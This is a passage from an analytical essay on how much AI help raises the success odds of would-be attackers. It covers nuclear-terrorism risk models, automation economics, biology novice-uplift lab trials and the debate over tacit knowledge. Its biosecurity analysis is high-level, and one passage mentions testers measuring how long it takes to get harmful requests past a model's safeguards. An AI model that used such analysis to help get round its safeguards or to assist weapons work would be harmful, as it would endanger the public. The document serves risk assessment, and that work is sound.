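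Neither side has much data. Downes and Hobbs observe that Bunn's figures for one of the four routes rest on two groups, neither of which succeeded. Bunn acknowledges that the success rate for that route may seem too high and says that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. Mueller gives all 20 obstacles the same quality, so the numbers can't reflect differences in difficulty.

The years since have not settled the matter either. Downes and Hobbs, writing about a decade after Bunn's article, knew of no large-scale nuclear terrorism. A decade without an attack had a 71 percent chance under Bunn's numbers and was almost certain under Mueller's, so it favours Mueller by a factor of only 1.4. Governments also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security during that decade, which may have lowered the risk that Bunn was estimating.

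Allison and Mueller also disagree about the consequences for policy. Allison considers the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance relatively insignificant when the harm would be so great. Mueller agrees that unlikely catastrophes can deserve attention but thinks some risks are small enough to accept, perhaps including one in a million per attempt. A small annual chance can still add up over many years. A chart published by NDU Press (2018) shows that an annual chance of 10 percent becomes a near certainty over 50 years. At one in a million a year, however, the total after 50 years would be only one in 20,000.

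Downes and Hobbs conclude that any single number for this risk is misleading, and that analysts should use the models to find out where they disagree and what to study next. The most useful thing to study here would be how often groups that clear the early obstacles also clear the later ones. If their chance of clearing each later obstacle is close to 0.5, Mueller's answer is roughly right, and if it is close to 0.9, Bunn's is.

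## How help on some steps changes performance on the rest

Mueller and Bunn give each obstacle a fixed chance of success. Similarly, premise 4 of the argument in the opening section assumes that the steps an AI system doesn't help with stay as hard as before. But someone who no longer has to do one step has more time for the others. Economists who study automation have worked out how much this can matter in a firm.

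### Time freed for the other tasks

Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as under the product rule. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can pay more attention to a difficult negotiation.

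As aleximas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of a task in this model is a × the hours the worker spends on it, where a is the worker's productivity. A worker with h hours and n tasks does best to divide the time equally, which gives an output of

(ah/n)ⁿ

If machines do k of the tasks, each with quality θ, output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose the manager has three tasks: scheduling meetings, writing a briefing and negotiating. The quality of each equals the share of the day the manager spends on it. With a third of the day for each, output is ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/27, or about 0.037, where 1 would be perfect work. Then the office buys software that does the scheduling with a quality of 0.5. If the manager still spends a third of the day on each of the other two tasks, output is 0.5 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18, which is 1.5 times the original. If the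 manager uses the freed time to spend half the day on each, output is 0.5 × ½ × ½ = 1/8, or about 3.4 times the original.

A test of scheduling alone would show only the factor of 1.5, and it could even get the direction of the effect wrong. Software with a quality of 0.2 is less than half as good as the manager at scheduling, but using it would still raise output by about a third, because the briefing and the negotiation would improve by more than the scheduling would worsen.

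The next table extends the example to more machines, all with a quality of 0.5.

| Tasks done by machine | Output if the manager doesn't move time | Output if the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that task-by-task reasoning is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A firm that compared machine and manager one task at a time would automate everything, since the machine scores 0.5 and the manager 0.33. It would do better to leave the manager one task, because a manager with only one task left does it perfectly.

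They also find that workers can earn more when machines do part of the job. Before automation, losing a tenth of the manager's day would reduce the firm's output by 0.010. With two tasks automated, it would reduce output by 0.025, so the manager's time is more valuable. They therefore argue that indices that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

Moving the freed time multiplies output by a further

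(n/(n − k))^(n − k)

This factor is 2.25 when a machine takes one of three equal tasks and 2.6 when it takes one of ten. For a single task it stays below about 2.72, however many tasks there are. But it grows quickly as machines take more tasks. If they take five out of ten, each remaining task gets twice as much time, and output rises by a further factor of 2⁵ = 32.

These figures depend on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose with the square root of time, the 32 would shrink to 5.7 and the 2.25 to 1.5. Extra hours also add little to a task the worker already does almost perfectly.

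### Smooth improvement and sudden adoption

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machine quality improves smoothly. Suppose the firm values perfect output at 1, keeps the manager, and pays a rent of 0.1 for every task it automates. It does best with no machines when machine quality is 0.48, but at 0.49 it does best to automate two tasks together, which raises output from 0.037 to 0.24, more than sixfold.

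Automating only one task would not be profitable at either quality. The first machine gives the manager more time for two tasks, and the second lets the manager concentrate on one. The gains cover the rent only if the firm uses both machines. With a rent of 0.01, the firm would start with one machine and add another later, so a firm may, but need not, automate several tasks at once.

### Where the freed time goes

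There is some evidence that people get better at the tasks they keep. In a field experiment in Singapore, machines took over collecting payment from supermarket cashiers, who then only scanned purchases. *Automation, Specialization, and Productivity* reports that their scanning productivity rose by more than 10 percent. The gain came from greater effort, not from learning or less switching between tasks, so it supports the general idea that performance on the remaining tasks can change, but gives less support to the focus mechanism. Scanning groceries is also very different from delicate laboratory work.

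People don't always spend saved time where it helps most. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans studies O-ring jobs in which workers can put extra time into tasks they find attractive. If the manager enjoys writing briefings and gives them all the time saved on scheduling, output is 0.5 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 1/9. That is three times the original output, while an equal split would give about 3.4 times. The choice matters more under the weakest-link rule, where output would stay at ⅓ because the negotiation would, whereas an equal split would raise it to ½.

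Doing one task can also teach a person something they need for another. *Workflows and Automation* models groups of related tasks in which practice at one raises productivity at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in a group then adds little or nothing to output, and less than automating the rest does, because workers keep doing some of those first tasks by hand to stay good at the ones machines can't do.

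Someone who hands over a task without realising how much they learned from doing it could do worse at the remaining tasks. Suppose software writes the manager's briefing at a quality of 0.5, and the manager negotiates at 0.25 instead of 0.5 because they know the material less well. Output is then 1.7 times the original instead of 3.4 times. For a would-be attacker, premise 4 could therefore be wrong in either direction. An AI system that explains published research saves reading time, but a novice who skips the reading may be less able to see why a later step has gone wrong.

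### Chains of neighbouring steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, it doesn't matter which tasks are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues show why the order can matter when AI does the work. A data scientist might ask an AI system to fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an *AI chain*. The data scientist saves time by not checking the intermediate results, but the whole chain has to succeed, and if it fails the AI system must try again.

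The expected human time for a chain of steps is the time it takes to prompt the AI system and check its final output once, divided by the product of the AI system's chances of success at each step.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, it gives AI only the last one, and the work takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of time. If it gives AI all three steps as a chain, the chain succeeds about 26 percent of the time, so the firm needs about four attempts at 4 units each, or 15.6 units in total. The firm therefore does best to give AI the middle step too, even though AI usually fails at it and a person would be quicker if that step were done on its own. Counting only the steps at which AI beats a person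 would understate the firm's use of AI, because the count would be one when the firm uses AI for all three.

In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the total falls to 24.2, though only the order has changed. Premise 3 is therefore vague about the order of the steps as well as their number.

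Here too, steady improvement in AI can have uneven effects. Demirer and colleagues describe a two-step workflow in which AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. Raising α from 0.85 to 0.90 reduces the time required only from 10.7 to 10.4 units, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the time to 7.4, because chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile at about 0.92.

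### Evidence on where people use AI

Demirer and colleagues test the model on two collections of workflows. One covers 872 American occupations, and they used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had recorded the sequence of steps. To identify which steps people actually give to AI, the researchers use labels based on millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

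The steps that people gave to AI clustered together more than chance would explain. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer in both cases than when the steps were randomly shuffled. Most runs were therefore a single step, and long runs were rare.

A task was also more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was. Across similar tasks in different occupations, each immediate neighbour done with AI was associated with a likelihood about 11 percentage points higher, or 4 to 6 points higher after controlling for the type of occupation or task. After those controls, AI use on tasks two places away had no detectable association.

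The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. Business processes whose AI-capable steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of their steps, even when the share of capable steps was the same. The estimates for occupations were in the same direction but small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the abstract of an earlier version, Demirer and colleagues listed this effect among the predictions that the evidence supported at the level of jobs. In the October 2026 version, they attribute the difference between the two sets of results to the quality of the orderings, since practitioners recorded the order of steps in the business processes and a language model inferred it for the occupations. That is plausible, but the labels for the business processes are rough too, because Demirer and colleagues copied them from the most similar occupational tasks.

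They describe all these results as associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. The data record which tasks people brought to Claude, but not whether they ran several steps without checking or did their remaining work any better. The results are therefore evidence about how people group steps when they use AI, but they provide little evidence about premise 4.

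### From firms to misuse

These models describe lawful firms, so applying them to misuse is mostly inference. The idea that time also limits attackers has some support. In the risk model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a novice's chance of success depends on the time they spend on an attempt, and people differ in how long they are willing to spend. An AI system that saves them time could therefore improve their chances.

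Clymer and colleagues measure how long testers take to get harmful requests past an AI model's safeguards, and they point out that this may exceed the time a user would save by having the request answered. In that case, the user has no extra time to spend on other steps. But their own model doesn't divide the time in an attempt among its steps, so it can't show which steps would improve.

Attackers can move money between attempts as well as between steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the proportional gain in the chance of a successful attack "efficacy uplift", and notes that attackers who are more likely to succeed "waste fewer resources on failed attacks" and can make more profit. They could spend that profit on further attempts, which efficacy uplift does not include.

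The focus mechanism has no effect on a step that time can't improve. Suppose a permit replaces the manager's negotiation, and the authorities grant it one time in ten whatever the manager does. With half the day each for scheduling and the briefing, the chance of success is ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 2.5 percent. Software that gets the scheduling right half the time leaves the whole day for the briefing and doubles the chance to 5 percent. Freeing time can't raise the chance above 10 percent, or above zero if the authorities never grant the permit.

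Time saved on other steps also can't supply a missing material or permission to enter a facility, unless a longer search would find another route. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to hold for steps that depend on access than for those that depend on practice, care or repeated attempts. Steps that depend on tacit knowledge fall in between, because extra time to practise should help, but a month may make little difference to a skill that takes years to learn.

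Lone actors may also adopt AI tools suddenly. They don't pay rent on each task, but learning to use a set of tools takes effort that may not be worthwhile until the tools cover enough of the project. If so, a small improvement in a model could change how people work, or whether they start a project at all, and a trial of the slightly weaker model would not predict the change.

An AI chain can include only steps that the system can carry out itself, so a physical step that only a person can do ends the chain. In Peppin and colleagues' biological chain, gathering information comes early, so some of the steps AI can do are probably next to each other. An AI chain could in principle cover every step of a computer attack. A refusal would also break a chain. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a break in the middle of a run adds more work than one at its start, because a break in the middle leaves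 the person with two outputs to check instead of one.

Their firms can also tell whether the final output is right, and can try again if it isn't. A novice may be unable to judge a technical plan without carrying it out, and by then an early mistake has used up materials as well as time. An expert who can spot the mistake by reading the plan gets much more out of the same chain of steps.

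## Biology trials of single tasks and of whole workflows

Biology researchers have run experiments to test whether novices can turn advice into results. Some covered single tasks, and a few covered longer laboratory projects. Participants in the largest laboratory trial used AI models from mid-2025 or earlier, which are well behind today's.

### Tests at a computer

The largest gains come from tests that people take at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices hard problems from eight sets of biology questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

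Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, which made up six of the eight sets, over two months, switching between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer problems, usually one each. When AI was allowed, participants could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

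Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices didn't use all the help available.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured a task closer to laboratory work. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not the same as a ratio of probabilities.

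*Odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Someone who succeeds one time in ten has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a 34 percent chance of success, 3.4 times the original. For someone who already succeeds half the time, the same odds ratio gives 82 percent, only 1.65 times the original. The product rule needs the ratio of the chances, q′/q, so an odds ratio overstates the proportional gain unless success is rare. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, because Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gain on any single set of questions was about fourfold, and the average gain can't exceed the largest.

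A score on hard questions also doesn't measure the quality of a step. People who write such tests choose questions that most people get wrong, but someone in a laboratory may mainly need answers that are easy to find online.

The planning studies by RAND and OpenAI from 2023 and 2024 found no statistically significant effect. They used models that are long out of date and included no laboratory work.

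### An eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with real laboratory work, which took place at Active Site, a research nonprofit, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

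Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These were mainly Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 families, with GPT-5 available from early August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Before the random split, every participant took a four-hour course on using AI.

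The trial had five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks (A, B and C here) and a final task. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The preregistered main outcome was passing all three core tasks. The trial was still not fully end-to-end, because participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also made some tasks, particularly task B, simpler than the real work.

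Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the pass rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues give the ratios and intervals.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Core task A | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core task C | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
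| Final task | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| A, B and C all passed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Five people without AI and four with AI completed the whole sequence. No difference in the table is statistically significant. Core task A comes closest, with a gap in AI's favour that would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on A was wider, at 80 percent with AI against 62 percent without, and was significant. This is the trial's best evidence of uplift on a single task, but it is one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for making more than one.

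### Fewer attempts and more partial progress

Pass rates alone don't capture all of the help. In the warm-up, 78 percent passed without AI and 82 percent with it, but the typical successful participant needed eight attempts without AI and only five with it. As the formula for retries implies, help with a step adds little to the final pass rate when people can keep trying. A trial that allowed only one attempt might have shown a much larger gap in pass rates.

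Participants with AI also passed task A about six days earlier on average. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the time saved should improve performance on the other tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on task C but not on task B. The trial can't show whether spare time affected either result, because participants chose which tasks to work on and the researchers released the tasks on different dates.

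Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into smaller stages and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 stages. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth stage has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. Under a model that accounts for the order of the stages, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

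The result can also depend on where the pass mark is set. The researchers lowered the pass mark for task C to a fifth of its original level after the trial, to match what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know which group each sample came from. The ratio is 1.54 for passing task C and 0.99 for an intermediate milestone on the same task, which the researchers judged by a different measurement.

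The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image. Heavier users did not do significantly better at A. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

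Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the sequence. With 150 people, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial had much less *power*, meaning the probability of detecting an effect that exists. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the chance from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have detected the effect only 36 percent of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the chance to about 17 percent, the trial would have detected the effect 73 percent of the time.

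So the result is poor evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues also fitted one model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of passing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

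Calling the benefit modest is fair for one task. But under the product rule, a chain of three steps that each improved by a factor of 1.42 would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed overall.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the sequence. They therefore expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio (upper limit 2.62). The predicted increase of 15 percentage points, however, is well outside the trial's interval for the difference, which runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the tasks were, but the trial does not show whether they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

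The same interval is also relevant to Righetti's risk model, in which AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to do the laboratory part of a project. The mid-2025 models fell short of that, at least with these users and in eight weeks. Righetti was also a senior author on the laboratory trial. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), he writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

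A real actor might have far more than 156 hours and could study at home, which the trial's rules forbade. But a real actor would also have to find a laboratory and materials, and might be using a model with its safeguards switched on.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If nothing else changed, that would be consistent with novices accounting for about a quarter of the present risk, because five times a quarter plus the remaining three quarters is double the total. The forecasters may have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether success in a trial carries over to a real attack.

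### What the product and weakest-link rules predict

Active Site's trial tested the same people on all three core tasks, so its results can show how the steps combine. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected pass rates of 53, 58.5 and 42 percent without AI, which multiply to a 13 percent chance of passing all three. They raised this estimate to 18.8 percent because they assumed that people who passed task A would be more likely than others to pass task C.

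The table compares the rules' predictions with the observed results. Participants had to pass A before attempting C, so C's pass rate already counts people who failed A as failures. Multiplying by A's pass rate would count those failures twice, so the product rule multiplies only the pass rates for B and C.

| | Completions, internet only | Completions, with AI | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
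| Product rule | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.30 |
| Weakest-link rule | 9 | 12 | 1.32 |
| Observed | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

The two rules predict almost the same proportional gain. The weakest-link prediction also depends on who is counted for step C. Among people who had passed A and so could attempt C, about 21 percent of the internet group and 26 percent of the AI group passed C. Counted this way, B is the limiting step in both groups, so the weakest-link rule predicts a ratio of 0.85, close to the 0.79 observed. But all these predictions fall well within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the measured uplift doesn't show which rule is more accurate. By the usual formula, detecting a 1.3-fold increase from a baseline of 6.6 percent would take roughly 2,200 people in each group.

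The number of people who completed all three tasks is more informative. The strict weakest-link rule holds only if people who pass the hardest task also pass the others, and here many did not. With AI, 12 people passed B and 14 passed C, but only four completed all three. Across both groups, the rule predicts 21 completions, but there were nine.

The product rule predicts about four completions, but nine people completed the whole sequence. If passing B and passing C were unrelated, nine or more completions would occur less than one time in fifty. Some people seem to have been good at everything. About a third of those who passed B completed the sequence (5 of 14 in the internet group and 4 of 12 in the AI group), whereas only 12 percent of the whole internet group and 18 percent of the whole AI group passed C. Part of the gap between prediction and result comes from the 25 people who dropped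 out or missed too many sessions, since the trial counted them as not finishing. But among the other 128, the product rule still predicts only 4.4 completions.

A product rule that allows for correlated skill therefore fits the trial better than either simple rule, although nine completions are limited evidence. The pattern of help also resembles premise 5. AI helped most clearly with A and did not visibly help with B. More than half the internet group could already do A, so even perfect help there could not have multiplied success by more than 1.8.

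### Wrong advice on core task B

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) clarified why the models failed to help with B. It reports a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, based on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

In core task B, people first make choices that require only a computer, then work at the bench. In the original trial, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were recorded as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of them passed the task. These figures make the bench work look like a larger share of the difficulty than it was, because many of the 56 had requested several options, of which only some were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right combination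 but the wrong method.

| Stage of core task B, AI group | Original record | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Made the right choices | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The figures in each column multiply to 16 percent. In the original record, the bench work is by far the limiting step. In the reanalysis, it is only slightly harder than the choices that came before it, and a language model should be useful for making those choices. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to the models' mistakes. Hong and colleagues had also seen the models make frequent errors on this task. People with AI requested materials sooner than people without it, but they requested the right ones at a similar rate.

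If the models had given all 60 people correct advice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have passed B instead of 12. By the product rule, if nothing else changed, the share who completed the whole sequence would have risen from 5 to nearly 11 percent. This is an upper limit, because those who made the right choices in spite of poor advice may well have been the more capable participants, and the rest might have done worse at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly write that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". The next section takes up the dispute over how much of the remaining failure reflects a lack of hands-on skill.

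The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. Novices write many such prompts, so the improvement could matter more to them than to experts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. The product rule gives some support to this, because better advice on B would improve results on one of the two tasks that most people failed. But this is a prediction based on the quality of advice, and the reanalysis included no new lab work.

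### A three-day chain with ten people

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller but came closer to a true chain of steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a three-day procedure in which each day's work depended on the previous day's. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

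| First attempt | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| All three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Each day's figures count only the people who passed the day before, so the daily gains of 1.25, 2.4 and 1 multiply to give the overall gain of 3. Most of that gain comes from day two, the limiting step for the internet group.

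With only ten participants, the trial is weak evidence. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so neither group's results show what participants could do without expert help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* does not claim statistical significance and describes the results as "consistent with" uplift.

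The figures for second attempts contain an error or an omission. The paper gives final success rates of three in five for the internet group and four in five for the AI group. But it reports that only one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that group's final rate two in five. The gap after two attempts is therefore either one person or two. If it is one, the second attempt halved the gap.

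UK AISI has run its own laboratory studies. Transformer quotes its finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve hands-on work with biological or chemical samples. Novices' success with AI does not by itself show uplift, because they might have succeeded without it. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices passed core task A with only the internet, which is more than many people would have expected on a task that depends so much on careful handling.

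### Evidence on 2026 models

As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much 2026 models help novices. The available evidence comes from single tasks. In April, Anthropic reported two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests. One trial involved writing a virology protocol, and the other involved a catastrophic biology scenario. Even a large gain in such a trial would not show what the same people could do in a laboratory.

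The newer models also reach the public in a different form from those in Active Site's trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the two are configurations of the same model. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology. A trial that gave novices the model without those safeguards would measure what it can do, but not what most users can get from it.

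Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many questions in step-level biology tests are now too easy to help distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult questions that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. An average over all the questions would understate those gains, because scores on the easy ones have no room to rise.

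OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol but that its models still fall short in some areas. A novice has to read a confusing result correctly to learn from a failed attempt, so progress on these tasks could make retries more useful. However, the test has no human participants, and novices using a model in the earlier studies often did worse than the model could alone.

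## The dispute over hands-on skill as the limiting step

Better advice might have got more people through core task B in Active Site's trial, but they would still have had to do the bench work themselves. Premises 3 and 4 of the opening section's argument often rest on the claim that AI can't improve bench work because such work depends on tacit knowledge. Risk analysts build this idea about tacit knowledge into their methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for example, grades would-be attackers partly by the tacit knowledge they have before they use any AI system.

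### Three senses of "tacit"

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (infed, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). The sociologist Harry Collins defines it more broadly in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), as knowledge that passes between scientists through personal contact but "cannot be, or has not been" set out in words, diagrams or formulae.

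Those are two different obstacles for an AI system, and writers on biosecurity often add a third. The wedding cake from earlier sections can illustrate all three.

- Some knowledge can't be put into words. An experienced baker can tell from the feel of the batter that it is ready, without being able to explain how.
- Some knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has written it down. The recipe's author always warms the bowl first and never thought to mention it.
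- Some skills take practice even when the instructions are complete. One sentence is enough to describe how to pipe a straight line of icing, but a beginner's lines will wobble for weeks.

An AI system may be able to infer an unwritten detail from related ones, or ask a question that reveals it. It can't practise for the user, but it may shorten the practice by pointing out mistakes. The hardest knowledge for it to supply is the kind nobody can put into words.

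*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) uses a slightly different classification, which is common in biosecurity. *Weak* tacit knowledge is the unwritten kind, *somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory, and *communal* tacit knowledge comes from combining many people's expertise. The article predicts that AI assistants could lower the barriers posed by weak and communal tacit knowledge but might do little to lower the one posed by muscle memory.

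Collins studied physicists' measurements of the *quality factor* of sapphire, which measures how slowly the crystal's vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million. Laboratories elsewhere could not get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow scientists then worked in Glasgow for a week. He returned to Glasgow in 1999, and that June the laboratory there measured more than 100 million for the first time.

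Much of what he taught the Glasgow group could have been written in a long letter. He hung the crystal from fine silk thread instead of steel wire, kept the thread short, and made small adjustments for days after the group would have accepted the reading. Other details were harder to describe. The thread needed a trace of grease, and nobody could put the right amount into words. He sometimes applied it by running the thread behind his ear, but some people's skin was too dry for this to work.

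Both sides of the biosecurity dispute could cite this case. Capable physicists failed for years until they worked alongside someone who knew how to make the measurement. But much of the knowledge they lacked had just not been written down, and Collins found no sign that the visitor had passed on the kind that is hardest to put into words, such as the ability to speak grammatically without knowing the rules.

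### The case for a lasting barrier

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written instructions never include everything their writers know. Water, equipment, materials and staff differ between laboratories, so people have to adapt a procedure before it will work in a new place. They learn many skills only by working side by side for a long time, often without noticing what they have learned. A team also builds up knowledge that no single member has, and much of it is lost when the team separates.

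She doubts that AI advice changes this. A novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. Covert programmes also usually start with little expertise, and the way they organise themselves to avoid detection makes learning harder.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from state weapons programmes, where trained staff with detailed documents still needed years to reproduce other people's work. This is good evidence that documents alone are not enough for production on that scale. It is weaker evidence about a small group with a simpler project, and about AI, which can answer questions as a document can't. She also writes that every form of tacit knowledge is necessary and that no individual can have them all. Taken literally, this would give a lone actor a step quality of zero, a much stronger claim than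 that the step is hard.

Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the website Second Thoughts, that biologists learn bench work by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons learn their work. Even moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette, a very precise dropper, can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. Someone in an improvised laboratory might not find out for weeks, if ever, why the work kept failing.

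The delay before a mistake becomes visible is the stronger part of this argument. At two minutes each, 50 attempts take less than two hours. If a mistake shows only after three weeks, the same person gets about 17 attempts a year and may learn little from each. A reader with laboratory experience commented that the essay exaggerates, since basic coordination is enough for most liquid handling, but this objection doesn't address the delay.

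Olvera concedes that "none of these difficulties is permanent". Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, specialists have to calibrate automated laboratories for each new workflow.

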